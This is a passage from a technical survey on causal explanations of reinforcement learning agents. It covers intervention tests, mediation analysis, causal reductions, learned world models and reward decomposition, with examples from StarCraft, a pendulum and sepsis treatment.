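The tree still doesn't show that an agent may take one action to make another possible. Psychologists call this pattern an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight, someone slips on the ice, and the slip causes an accident. The storm didn't cause the slip, but there would have been no ice without it. The *distal action* is the future action that depends most on the present one, as training marines depends on building a barracks. This differs from a distal cause in psychology, which lies far back in the past.

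*Distal Explanations* predicts this action with a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence of past states and actions. Each training sequence ends with one of the last actions in a causal chain, and the network learns to output the next action in that chain and the expected total reward. The program adds the predicted action to the sentence only if that action appears in the causal chain of the present action.

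One sample answer explains why an agent trains marines instead of building a barracks. According to the answer, the army is smaller than the optimal number of 18, so training marines is more desirable, as it enables an attack that serves the goal of destroying units and buildings. The example gives the army's actual size as 10 and the comparison value as 5, and it is unclear where the 18 comes from.

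A network trained this way learns what usually comes next, whether or not the present action makes it possible. If an agent habitually attacks after training marines, the network will predict an attack even when the army was already large enough to attack without them. Checking the prediction against the causal chain removes actions unconnected to the present one, but it can't show whether the later action depended on the present one in this particular state.

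An agent with a world model allows a more direct test, in which the model predicts the later action's effect with and without the present action. In the simplified game, trying to build a barracks has no effect without a depot and succeeds with one, so the first depot enables it. An eighth depot would not change that prediction. *Distal Explanations* notes that a system with a model of its environment could find distal actions from their preconditions, but its own agents have no such model, so it has to approximate.

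### Looking back and looking ahead

All these answers trace an action forward to its results. Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, also generate answers that trace it back to its causes. Their method requires a causal graph whose arrows have positive or negative weights. It builds an *explanation tree* with the variable being explained at the root. In a backward-looking answer, the branches lead to that variable's causes, then to their causes, and so on to a chosen depth. The branches lead to the variable's effects instead when the answer is forward-looking.

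The main illustration is a fictional patient, Hans, whose health is below average. The program compares each cause with its average and checks the sign of the arrow from that cause to health. Hans is old and age harms health, so the program puts his age after "because". It puts his good nutrition after "despite", since good nutrition helps health. If the same pattern holds for several consecutive years, the program merges those years into one statement that his health has been below average throughout.

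Both devices would be useful for an agent's causal chain. Words like "despite" could separate the costs of a depot from its benefits, which influence weights can't do. Merging would let one sentence cover twenty steps in which money limited what the agent could buy. However, the method assumes linear effects, so each arrow keeps the same sign and strength in every state the graph covers.

Dhami and Kersting partly avoid this problem by using several graphs in a small game called CoinRunner. The player, Mario, starts with 20 points and loses one per second until he reaches the goal. If he runs into the enemy, a Goomba, after collecting a power-up, he earns 9 points. Without the power-up, the collision ends the game with a score of −20. The researchers programmed the agent rather than training it. It fetches the power-up, then attacks the enemy and finally heads for the goal, with occasional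 deviations. They recorded 500 games and learned separate graphs for three situations, depending on whether the power-up and the enemy were still there.

When asked why Mario is targeting the Goomba, the program gives a sensible backward-looking answer. He was already targeting it in the previous step, he hasn't run into it yet, and he has collected the power-up. The program also gives a less helpful forward-looking answer, that targeting the enemy makes a collision more likely but has a negative effect on the score and on killing the enemy.

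The forward-looking answers reach only one step ahead. In the step after Mario takes aim, the enemy is usually still alive and Mario has lost points for the time that passed. The benefit comes later and appears in the answer to another question, why Mario jumped on the Goomba, where the collision raises the score by about 4.3 to 4.5 points in the next step. Joining the two answers would give the real reason for aiming, which is that it leads to a collision that earns points.

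The answers also depend on how the graph was learned. Dhami and Kersting used three methods, and with VARLiNGAM the backward-looking answer left out the power-up. The forward-looking answer said that targeting the enemy helps Mario to collect the power-up, which he already has. People wrote this agent's rules, so we can tell that the answer is wrong. If the agent had been trained instead, a user who saw only this fluent answer would have no reason to doubt it.

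### Letting a language model write the sentence

Fixed templates produce stiff sentences, and a language model could easily write better ones. The closest evidence on how reliable those sentences would be comes from work on decision trees, not causal chains. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025; not the group behind CausalXRL) trained a tree to imitate an agent and gave the path for one decision to a language model as a list of rules. The prompt also described the environment and included sample explanations. For comparison, the researchers gave the language model raw sequences of states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour.

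With the tree's path, the language models invented significantly fewer facts than with the other inputs. An expert also judged GPT-4's explanations in a simulated search and rescue, with 20 samples per condition. One type of agent explored the building before clearing rubble. When this agent was pursuing a long-term goal, GPT-4 named the goal correctly in 25% of cases with the path and 5% with the raw sequences. For short-term goals, it was correct in 70% of cases with the path and 95% with the raw sequences. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may do better. But a tree's path contains only the conditions for the choice, so the language model has to guess the goal, and a long-term goal is presumably harder to guess.

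A causal chain would supply the later steps, so a language model should have less to guess. The new risk is that language models can draw on a lot of information about StarCraft and might add effects that are missing from the chain. Given the chain for building a worker, a model might add that more workers bring in more money. That is true of the game, but Yu and colleagues' learned graph has no such arrow. The sentence would sound better than the template's, but it would hide a gap in the graph that the user should know about. Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople struggle to spot invented facts, and one that happens to be true of the game would be even harder to notice. As a precaution, a program could extract every causal claim from the finished text and reject any that has no matching arrow in the chain.

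### What the writer of an explanation has to choose

How long an answer should be depends on what the reader already knows. Madumal and colleagues make this point too, but assume that the program has no information about the reader. "To get more marines" may be enough for a StarCraft player, while a newcomer also needs to hear about the barracks and possibly the rule that connects them with depots. A reasonable default would be to keep any variable needed to make sense of the next step in the answer, even if it isn't a direct parent of the reward.

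The target reward also affects how informative the answer is. In Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft examples, every answer ends with the goal of destroying more units and buildings, whatever the agent did, so the user learns nothing new from that part after the first time. When the reward is this distant, it may be better to end the answer at something nearer, such as the size of the army, and mention the final goal only once.

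If the user doesn't name an alternative, whoever writes the explanation has to pick one, and the choice can change the answer. For example, an agent's first depot uses resources but unlocks barracks when the alternative is doing nothing, whereas if the alternative is trying to build a barracks, the answer is that the depot has to come first. A lander with continuous throttles has infinitely many alternatives. Leaving the engine off is an obvious one to use, but a user may be more interested in why the thrust wasn't slightly weaker.

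Finally, the writer has to decide whether to state how uncertain the answer is. The distal model's explanations don't, although uncertainty was one of the ten concepts its designers found in people's explanations of the agent. Khan and colleagues' course adviser gave an expected frequency with its recommendations. Similarly, a program could simulate many futures and report how often a chain occurs, for example that the new barracks leads to more marines in 80 out of 100 futures (an invented figure), but this wouldn't reveal mistakes in the graph. To express doubt about an arrow, the program could learn several graphs from different samples of the data and report how many contain the arrow.

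## Testing the chain by intervention

A causal chain comes from a learned model, so it can be wrong about the game. Unlike Yu and colleagues' artificial environment, StarCraft has no list of true causal links to check the chain against. A tester can instead return the game to the moment of the decision, make the agent do something else and see what happens.

### The total effect of an action

The tester saves the state $s_t$ and runs the game many times from there with the agent's action $a$, then many times with an alternative $a'$. The policy picks all the later actions in both cases. The *total effect* is the difference between the average returns:

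$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[G_a] - \mathbb{E}[G_{a'}],$$

where $G_a$ is the return when the tester imposes action $a$ in state $s_t$, whatever the policy would have chosen.

Suppose the agent gets 6 marines on average over a fixed period if it builds a depot and 2 if it does nothing (invented numbers, without discounting). The total effect is 4 marines. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3, then with 100 runs of each action the estimated effect has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.42. An effect of 4 marines would be obvious, but one of half a marine could easily be chance. Using the same random numbers for both actions usually reduces the standard error, because good luck then tends to raise both returns.

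This test could settle the doubt about Yu and colleagues' main example, in which an agent with seven depots built four more, and six marines followed. If the agent got as many marines without the extra depots, the chain would describe real rules of the game but give no reason for the action over those four steps.

### The part that passes through the barracks

The total effect doesn't show which causal route produced it. To find out, the tester adds a third set of runs. In these runs, the agent builds the depot, but the tester holds the number of barracks at each step to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

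| Runs | Average marines |
|---|---|
| Build a depot | 6 |
| Do nothing | 2 |
| Build a depot, with the barracks from "do nothing" | 3 |

Write $M$ for the barracks and $G_{a, M(a')}$ for the return in the third set of runs. The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$\text{TE} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[G_a] - \mathbb{E}[G_{a, M(a')}]}_{\text{through barracks: } 6 - 3 = 3} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[G_{a, M(a')}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{a'}]}_{\text{other routes: } 3 - 2 = 1}$$

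So 3 of the 4 extra marines came through the barracks. The other came some other way, perhaps because the depot raised the limit on the army.

The split depends on where the tester starts. The tester could instead give the barracks from the depot runs to an agent that does nothing. Suppose this produces 4 marines. The barracks now seem to account for only 2 extra marines. Adding the 1 from other routes gives 3, one short of the total. The missing marine requires both the barracks and the room for a larger army, and the first method counts it towards the barracks.

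Researchers call this kind of calculation *mediation analysis*. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for several mediators at once, which adds a leftover term because the separate effects need not sum to the total effect. The effects of mediators on the same path also overlap. In Build-Marine, the reward is 1 per new marine, so holding the number of new marines fixed would remove the entire effect. The marines would then account for all 4 units of the effect, and the barracks for 3 of the same 4.

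It is also hard to hold one variable fixed without disturbing others. If the tester deletes each new barracks, the agent has still paid for it, so the test counts the effects of the lost money as effects of losing the barracks. If the tester blocks the order before the agent pays, the agent keeps money it would have spent and may keep trying to build. Either way, the resulting state is unusual, which may change the policy's actions. The result is hard to interpret unless the tester reports what happened to the money and whether the agent's later actions could change.

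Single arrows are easier to test. A tester who can edit the game's state could add ten workers and check the money at the next step. This should reveal the arrow from workers to money that Yu and colleagues' program missed. Moving the clock forward and changing nothing else would show that game time doesn't produce depots.

### Effects through the game and through later choices

Some of an action's effect may come from the agent behaving differently afterwards. In the earlier example, the policy builds barracks only once it has ten depots, so building four more makes an agent with seven move on to barracks. To separate the policy's influence from the environment's, the tester can have the agent do nothing instead of building the four depots, then force it to copy the later actions from the depot run. The barracks still appear, because seven depots are enough to allow them, so their link to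 the new depots comes from the policy.

Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for one recorded episode. Let $y$ be the recorded outcome and $Y_a$ the outcome if the agent had taken the alternative action $a$. Let $Y_{\text{mix}}$ be the outcome if it had kept its original action but everyone had later acted as they would have after $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - y = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}] - y)}_{\text{through later actions}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mix}}])}_{\text{through the environment}}.$$

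(They write the last term with the opposite sign and subtract it.) The averages cover only chance events that fit the recorded episode. The program first infers what those events could have been, then changes the action and replays the episode with them. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 samples of the chance events for each estimate.

In a sepsis simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given a different treatment, the chance of success would have been 82%. Later actions account for 37.4 percentage points of this, and changes in the patient's state account for 44.6. The first figure means that the original treatment at step 10 would have led to success about 37% of the time if the clinician and the assistant had then acted as they would have after the different treatment.

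The order of the comparison matters here too. In a second experiment, two trained agents carry coloured objects across a grid, following instructions from a language model. Some cells impose random penalties, which are smaller for an agent carrying an object of the matching colour. Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. They measured the effect through later actions as above, but measured the effect through the environment by keeping the original later actions. These two effects did not add up to the total effect, but the two in the formula did.

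When several agents act, the part of the effect that passes through their actions must also be divided among them. For 8,728 alternative actions in failed sepsis treatments, the effects through the clinician and through the assistant often didn't add up to their joint effect, with gaps of up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added. They suggest using these contributions to assign blame. In the case above, a clinician who couldn't have foreseen the assistant's responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice.

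The method also divides the environment's part among the later states, according to how much knowing the chance events at each step would reduce the uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis case, almost all of the uncertainty came from step 13. This division helps in deciding which step to examine, but it doesn't measure which state carried the effect. If nothing in the game or the policy is random, the method can't divide the effect.

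### Disturbing a whole policy

Testing one action at a time reveals little about a policy's general strengths and weaknesses. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, disturb many actions at once. They let a trained policy choose each action $A_t$, add a small random shift $\delta A_t$ before carrying it out, and record the states, actions and rewards. They then look for a much smaller causal model that accounts for the changes in total reward.

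The small model has only two variables. $Y$ is the total reward, or the reward over a chosen period, and $Z$ is a single number that the program calculates from all the states and actions in the episode. If $i$ stands for the list of shifts, the model is

$$Z = W_1 + \omega(i), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + W_0,$$

where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are independent Gaussian noise, $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect, and the learned function $\omega$ turns the whole list of shifts into one shift of $Z$. Another learned function, $\tau$, computes $Z$ from the episode.

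The program trains both functions towards *interventional consistency*, meaning that two ways of predicting the result of a disturbance agree. One way is to disturb the real actions, run the episode and calculate $Z$ and $Y$ from what happened. The other is to convert the disturbance into a shift of $Z$ and use the small model to predict $Z$ and $Y$. The reduction is exactly consistent if the two ways give the same probability distribution for every list of shifts. In practice, the program makes the distributions as similar as it can.

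Different functions $\tau$ might fit equally well and tell different stories about the policy. Kekić and colleagues prove that this can't happen if an exactly consistent reduction exists and the following conditions hold:

- Noise and shifts simply add to the states and actions, and the noise in the rewards is independent of the noise in the states and actions.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise meets this condition.
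- $Z$ has some effect on $Y$, so $\alpha \neq 0$.
- The consistency holds for every possible combination of shifts to the states and actions.

$Z$ is then unique up to scale and an added constant. Consistency fixes the average of $Z$ under every shift of the noise distribution, so the difference between any two candidates must average to zero under every shift. This average is a convolution of the difference with the noise, and a Fourier transform turns it into a product of their transforms. The noise's transform is never zero, so the difference's transform must be zero everywhere, and the two candidates are the same.

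The theorem doesn't cover the experiments with trained policies, because Kekić and colleagues shifted only the actions there, not the states. They suspect that infinitely many reductions can fit if the shifts miss part of the range and the training compares only means and variances. To discourage strange solutions, they add a penalty when the distribution of $Z$ is far from normal. The program found the right reductions in ten artificial systems that met the theorem's conditions and had known answers.

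The first trained policies in Kekić and colleagues' experiments swing a pendulum upright by applying torque. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policies have to build up momentum. The researchers disturbed the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as $Y$. The learned $\tau$ then shows which values of the angle, speed and torque go with high or low rewards at each time.

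For one policy, the reduction showed better results when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The group's conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026), give average rewards of −28.01 and −30.38, respectively. The physics is symmetrical, so the bias must come from the policy. The simulation draws the starting angle at random, so the comparison is a fair experiment even though nobody shifted the angle. An older, linear version of the method missed the bias because it can give each variable only one weight per time step.

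For a second policy, $\omega$ indicated that more negative torque would improve the reward, especially later on. This policy often let the pendulum tip to the positive side and then pushed it through a full turn to bring it back up. A more negative torque at the top would have kept it from tipping.

Kekić and colleagues also studied a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis with air-powered muscles. The arm did well when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it came, and badly when it swung forward too early. It also did worse with balls that came towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. This is consistent with a plot of 400 missed balls, in which more passed above the racket than below it and more passed on the outer side. The finding about early swings is less certain than the one about the balls, because the arm's position depends partly on the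 incoming ball, so a difficult ball might cause both the early swing and the miss. One could test this by delaying the swing for the same set of balls.

Kekić and colleagues simulated ten million episodes for each policy, with 100 episodes for each of 100,000 lists of shifts. For the pendulum, that is two billion steps, 2,000 times as many as training the policy took. For table tennis, it is ten million rallies, more than any real robot could play, and generating the data took about 3,400 hours of processor time.

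The method summarises which patterns matter across many episodes, whereas a causal chain lists the steps from one depot to one marine. Small shifts suit a continuous action such as a torque better than a choice between a depot and a barracks, although Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers from which a policy draws its discrete choices. They kept the shifts small enough not to ruin the policy's play, so the results apply to small deviations from the policy and not to other strategies.

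### When a chain is true of the agent

A chain can pass every test in the simulator and still not explain why the agent chose an action, because the tests would give the same results if the agent had chosen it at random. To learn why the agent chose it, one has to intervene on the process that produces the choice.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, draw a causal graph of the agent's decision process. One version of the graph runs from the state variables to the action under a fixed policy. To use it on the depot, a tester would give the policy a changed state and see whether it still chose the depot. A variable counts as a cause if changing it can change the action, possibly after some other variables have also changed. (A further condition requires that those other changes alone wouldn't have altered the action.)

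Each cause also gets a responsibility score. If no other variable has to change, the score is the share of the variable's possible values that would lead to a different action. For example, if the number of barracks can be anything from 0 to 4, and the agent would no longer build a depot for three of those five values, the score is 3/5. The program divides the score by two if one other variable has to change first, and by three if two have to change.

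This test works directly on a trained neural network, since the tester only needs to feed it different states, whereas a surrogate decision tree only imitates the policy. The number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of variables, but six variables are manageable. The test covers only the first link, from the present state to the choice, so it doesn't show whether the agent chose the depot in order to build marines later.

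The other version of Nashed and colleagues' graph covers later consequences. It contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and the equations that a planning program solves to find the best action. In their example, a robot that may break down moves around a grid with four goals and turns left at a fork. When the robot loses a point for each repair, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of this choice. When it gains two points instead, the analysis exposes a badly designed reward, because one of the two goals is no longer a cause and the robot plans to stop on the way for repeated repairs.

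Changing a reward in those equations changes the action immediately, because the planner solves them again. A trained policy wouldn't adjust immediately. If someone removed the rule that barracks need a depot, the Build-Marine policy would receive the same six numbers as before and make the same choice. It could respond to the change only after more training, which would make it a different policy.

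(Nashed and colleagues also asked 189 people to rank seven explanations for each of three driving clips. People preferred the causal explanations to simpler ones of the same type, but a preference isn't evidence that an explanation is true of the agent.)

This difference also limits Yu and colleagues' argument that explanations are more faithful when the same model trains the agent and explains it. They contrast their approach with explanations added after training, such as saliency maps, which can misrepresent how the agent decides. Their argument is strongest where the model is wrong, as it is in Build-Marine. The learned model there has no arrow from workers to money, so extra workers would have brought in no extra income in its simulated games. A chain for "build a worker" that leaves out income may therefore accurately describe what the policy learned from those games, even though it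 is wrong about StarCraft. An explanation from a more accurate model, fitted after training, would include income as a reason for the action, although the agent did not learn that reason in training.

The trained policy acts without the model, so deleting the model's arrow from depots to barracks would change the chain but not the agent's next action. The model also changed during training, as the program repeatedly searched for the graph again and refitted the equations. The policy may have learned a behavior from an early version of the model, while the explanation comes from the last one. Training also rewards the policy for good returns regardless of how it gets them, so it could learn to build depots at the right moments without representing barracks as the reason.

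The argument would be much stronger for an agent that plans with its causal model at every step, as Ding and colleagues' agent does. Deleting an arrow from that model could change the agent's action, so a tester could see which arrows the choice depends on. For an agent like Yu and colleagues', a comparable test would be to train several policies with the arrow and several without it, then compare how often they build depots. This would show whether the arrow matters for learning the habit, but not what happens inside a particular policy.

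Another approach is to build the policy so that its decisions can't bypass the concepts used to explain them. Rountree and colleagues warn that a driving system might activate a concept such as "passenger pickup" that has no influence on what the car does. They therefore replace the final part of a trained network with one in which all information has to pass through named concepts. One of their test cases is an aircraft controller trained by reinforcement learning to follow another plane, with concepts such as "climb" and "dive". Mediation analysis then measures how much each concept contributes to the controls. The results describe the new network, which imitates the original, so they explain the aircraft's behaviour only if the new network is controlling it.

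### When only logged data exist

A hospital can't rerun a patient's treatment, and many companies have records of a system but no simulator. They may still be able to estimate the total effect if their records show both actions being taken in similar states and include everything that influenced the choice. The second condition is easy to meet when the actions were chosen by a program whose inputs are all on file. It is much harder to meet when a doctor chose them, because the doctor may have noticed that a patient looked pale without writing it down. If paler patients are sicker and doctors give them the stronger drug, the drug will look worse than it is.

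When the log gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ with which the policy picked each action, one can estimate the average return for action $a$ by

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[G_a] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]}{\pi(a \mid s_i)}\, G_i.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 for records in which the agent took action $a$ and 0 for the others. An action that the agent picks 1% of the time gets a weight of 100, which makes up for its rarity. Later actions need no weights if the log was generated by the policy being explained.

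Weighting can't supply missing data. If the agent took the alternative on only 10 of 1,000 visits to one state, and returns have a standard deviation of 3 marines, the alternative's average return has a standard error of about 0.95 marines. If the agent never took it, the formula gives 0 for the alternative, whatever its real effect. A model could still give an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

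Estimating mediated effects also requires assuming that the log records anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Even if the agent chose randomly between building the depot and doing nothing, the later number of barracks wasn't chosen randomly. In a full StarCraft match, an enemy attack could destroy both barracks and marines. If the log doesn't record attacks, part of their effect on the marines will look like an effect of the barracks.

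Questions about a particular episode are even harder to answer. Suppose two treatments each work for half of all patients, and one patient has failed to recover on the first. Both treatments may work for the same people, in which case the second would also have failed. Or each may work for exactly the people the other doesn't help, in which case the second would have worked. The data fit both possibilities equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which is true.

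Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which roughly means that good luck under one action is never bad luck under another. Under this assumption, both treatments in the example would work for the same patients. They point out that some model satisfying the assumption fits any set of transition probabilities and policies, so observed data cannot refute it. Where the assumption seems doubtful, they suggest reporting bounds, which in this example run from 0 to 1.

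A small experiment in the real system may be more useful than further analysis of the log. When the agent's estimated values for two safe actions are almost equal, it could choose between them at random and record the probabilities. This reduces reward only slightly and provides comparisons that the log lacks for close decisions. It doesn't help with actions that have much lower estimated values, which are often the ones people ask about.

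## Explaining delayed effects without named variables or a causal graph

The methods described so far need a short list of named variables, and an agent that sees only images has no such list. In Cartpole, for example, one image contains 720,000 numbers, although four are enough to describe how the cart and pole move (Volodin, 2021, *CauseOccam*). Testing every pair of pixels for a causal link would take far too long. It also wouldn't explain much, because one pixel at the next step can depend on every pixel at the current step.

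A program can try to learn a few useful variables from the images. Otherwise, the action has to be explained without a causal graph, and the explanation loses part of the causal chain.

### Learning the variables from images

CauseOccam trains three neural networks together. The first turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features. The second takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features, the reward and whether the episode ends. The third rebuilds the image from the features, or in some versions only predicts the reward. Without the third network, the first could set every feature to a constant, which would be easy to predict but useless.

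As in *SPARTAN*, the program learns a probability for each possible arrow and switches the arrow on or off at random during training. It tries to solve

$$\min\ (\text{number of arrows}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{predict}} \leq c_1, \quad L_{\text{rebuild}} \leq c_2,$$

where the two $L$ terms are the errors in predicting the next step and rebuilding the image, and the user sets the limits $c_1$ and $c_2$. While an error is above its limit, the program gives that error more and more weight. Once the error falls below the limit, the program can concentrate on removing arrows.

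The earlier *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) started from given features, penalised large weights and removed arrows from the causal graph if their weights became small. Volodin argues that this penalty doesn't work in a network with several layers, because a later layer can scale up the effect of a small weight. Influence weights have the same scaling problem.

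Volodin's most informative test uses five counters, which the agent sees as an image of five digits with the pixels shuffled. Each of the five actions raises one counter by 1. Volodin expected a graph with 24 arrows, but after about 7.5 hours the program found a simpler one that is also correct. It contains four of the counters and the number of steps since the start. Since each step raises one counter by 1, the fifth counter is the number of steps minus the other four counters. The end of the episode depends only on the number of steps, so including that number as a feature saves several arrows.

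This graph would be awkward to use for an explanation because the action that raises the missing counter has no arrow to any feature. Someone who asked what the action does would learn nothing about the counter, although they could see the digit change on the screen. The graph with the fewest arrows doesn't necessarily use the variables that people would choose.

The features also have no names. Volodin could identify them by checking how closely they followed the true counters, but this requires already knowing the true variables. When these are unknown, he suggests using existing techniques for finding what parts of a network respond to. He also expects that a couple of labelled examples, such as "cart going left" and "cart going right", could be enough to name a velocity feature, but he doesn't test this.

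It is unclear how far the method scales. In a five-by-five grid world, the method took about 3 minutes to find the two coordinates of the player and 6 hours when the observation also included a health bar. Volodin reports no results for the full version of this game, which has keys, chests and a lamp. Training sometimes gets stuck on a graph with too many arrows, even in a simple test environment. Volodin proves that finding the features and the sparsest graph together is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

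*Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) also describes a program that learns a sparse graph over learned variables, including variables learned from images. In a test with known causes, the program found most of the true links. All seven that it missed concerned how the force between two objects weakens with distance, probably because this effect was small compared with the other forces. A penalty on links tends to remove any link that improves the next prediction only slightly. This is a serious weakness for explaining delayed effects, because a small effect can add up over many steps. The learned variables also still lack names. In one learned graph, the parents of the third variable are variables 3, 6, 8, 14 and 15.

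People can avoid the naming problem by choosing the intermediate quantities themselves. *CausalWM* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot videos. Its 16-billion-parameter world model takes a video and either an instruction or a series of robot movements. It first predicts the *optical flow*, which shows how each point in the image moves, and then *point maps*, which give the points' positions in space. It generates the future video last. A mask in the network prevents the later predictions from influencing the earlier ones.

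A user can look at the motion CausalWM predicts and see, for example, that it expects a cup to slide. But Xu and colleagues chose which quantities the model predicts and ordered them from simple to complex, so it doesn't search for unknown causes. The model also predicts the motion for a whole clip before it predicts the positions, so the step from one to the other doesn't show that a push at one moment moved the cup at the next. CausalWM ranked first on a benchmark for robot videos in September 2026, which is evidence that it predicts well but not that it identifies the correct causes.

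### Comparing simulated futures

A world model can simulate what follows from an action even if nobody knows the causal graph, but the result is hard to describe. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) trains classifiers to recognise concepts that people have defined in advance. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. The classifiers detect, for example, whether the agent is next to a wall or a trap, and whether an action leads to the goal or into the forest. The designer marks each outcome as good or bad.

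The user can ask about a whole strategy, such as why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program first builds a policy that follows the user's suggestion:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

$Q_t$ contains the agent's own values and $Q_I$ adds a bonus for the suggested actions. The bonus shrinks with the distance $d$ from the present state as $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, which is about 0.37 at $d = \sigma$ and 0.0001 at $d = 3\sigma$. The new policy therefore follows the suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. This makes it possible to compare strategies, not just single actions.

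(The printed formula for the bonus appears to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the reward for the agent's own action from the reward for the suggested one. If these are 5 and 3, the bonus is proportional to −2 and makes the suggested action even less attractive.)

The program then simulates the most likely future under each policy, translates both into concepts and reports the concepts that appear in only one of them. For example, it might report that only the suggested route leads past the monster.

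Listing the consequences that classifiers detect works with images if the classifiers do, but it leaves out the links between the consequences. For the supply depot, a list might contain "barracks" and "marines" without showing that barracks make marines possible. Comparing sets of consequences also ignores how often each one happens. If one route enters the forest once and the other ten times, the forest may not appear in the answer.

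Two simulated futures can also differ for reasons unrelated to the action. If an enemy attacks in only one simulation, the agent may lose its marines because of the attack, but the comparison would make its choice of building look responsible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* makes the general point that if hidden background factors change between the two simulations, comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the action, however realistic both futures look.

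In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train world models to keep these factors fixed. Their *counterfactual world model* uses the agent's observations as a reference to predict what would have changed if the agent had acted differently with the same luck. It doesn't have to predict the enemy's attack from scratch, because the recording already shows it. Kim and colleagues found these models easier to learn than ordinary world models when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions.

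They use the model to train agents, not to explain them. The agent compares its actual return with the predicted return for the alternative, so it doesn't give an action credit for good luck. The same comparison could answer a user's question about an action. It would show what the action changed, but the user would still have to work out which of the changes produced the reward. (The causal reductions of Kekić and colleagues go further in summarising an episode, compressing it into a single number that predicts the reward.)

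### Taking the agent's value estimate apart

Instead of simulating the future, one can look for more detail in the values that the agent learned. In *reward decomposition*, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as an explanation method in 2019, the agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

Take the lander that fires its engine to lower the risk of a crash from 5% to 1%. If a crash costs 100 points, the expected loss falls from 5 to 1. With invented values for the other rewards and no discounting of the crash, the comparison could look like this:

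| Kind of reward | Fire the engine | Engine off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting closer to the site | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Reducing the tilt | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fuel | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Crash | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | +7 |

The largest benefit is the lower risk of a crash, which a causal chain built from the most likely future would leave out. The table also separates drawbacks from benefits.

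Reward decomposition needs no world model and no named state variables, so it works with images. But it needs a reward with several meaningful parts, and the agent has to learn their values separately. In Build-Marine the only reward is for new marines, so the decomposition would have a single row. Reward decomposition also shows only what kind of reward an action leads to, not how the action leads to it. The lander's table doesn't mention speed or position, or show whether a benefit comes after two steps or fifty.

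*Experiential explanations* (Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) use additional models, trained alongside the policy, to learn how each source of reward influences the agent in different states. An explanation can then point to a source of reward or danger that attracts the agent to one route or deters it from another, but it leaves out the steps between the action and the reward.

The running record that Yau and colleagues keep during training supplies some of these steps. Suppose that for each state and action, the record contains $H(s', a')$, the expected number of later visits to state $s'$ with action $a'$, counting later visits for less in the same way as later rewards. The agent's value is then

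$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s', a'} H(s', a')\, R(s', a'),$$

where $R$ is the reward. Yau and colleagues prove that their record is consistent with the agent's values in this sense. In their example with two equally good routes, the record shows which one the agent expects to take.

The record can reveal mistaken expectations, such as the blackjack player's. But it needs a manageable description of the states, because counting visits to individual camera images is pointless when hardly any image occurs twice.

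The entries can also be ambiguous. With a discount factor of 0.97, an entry of about 0.5 could mean a 50% chance of visiting a state immediately or a visit that is certain to happen 23 steps later. The record therefore shows which states the agent expects, but it does not reliably show their order or link one state to another. For the depot, it could include states with more barracks and states with more marines without connecting the two.

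### Showing what the state should have been

People sometimes want to know how to get an agent to act differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues point out that people without technical training can't retrain an agent but may be able to change its surroundings. Their program therefore generates an image of a state in which the agent should have preferred the action the user wanted.

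The agent uses DreamerV3, a popular method that trains a policy inside a learned world model. The world model stores the state as a list of unlabelled numbers but can turn them back into an image. Singh and colleagues add a *reverse world model*, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action in between. To train it, they remove the rewards from the recorded sequences, reverse the order and pair each image with the action that led to it.

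To answer a question, the program takes these steps:

1. The user names the action that they wanted.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the next state if the agent had taken that action.
3. The reverse world model takes this predicted state and the action and generates a state that could have come before.
4. The user compares the generated image with what the agent actually saw.

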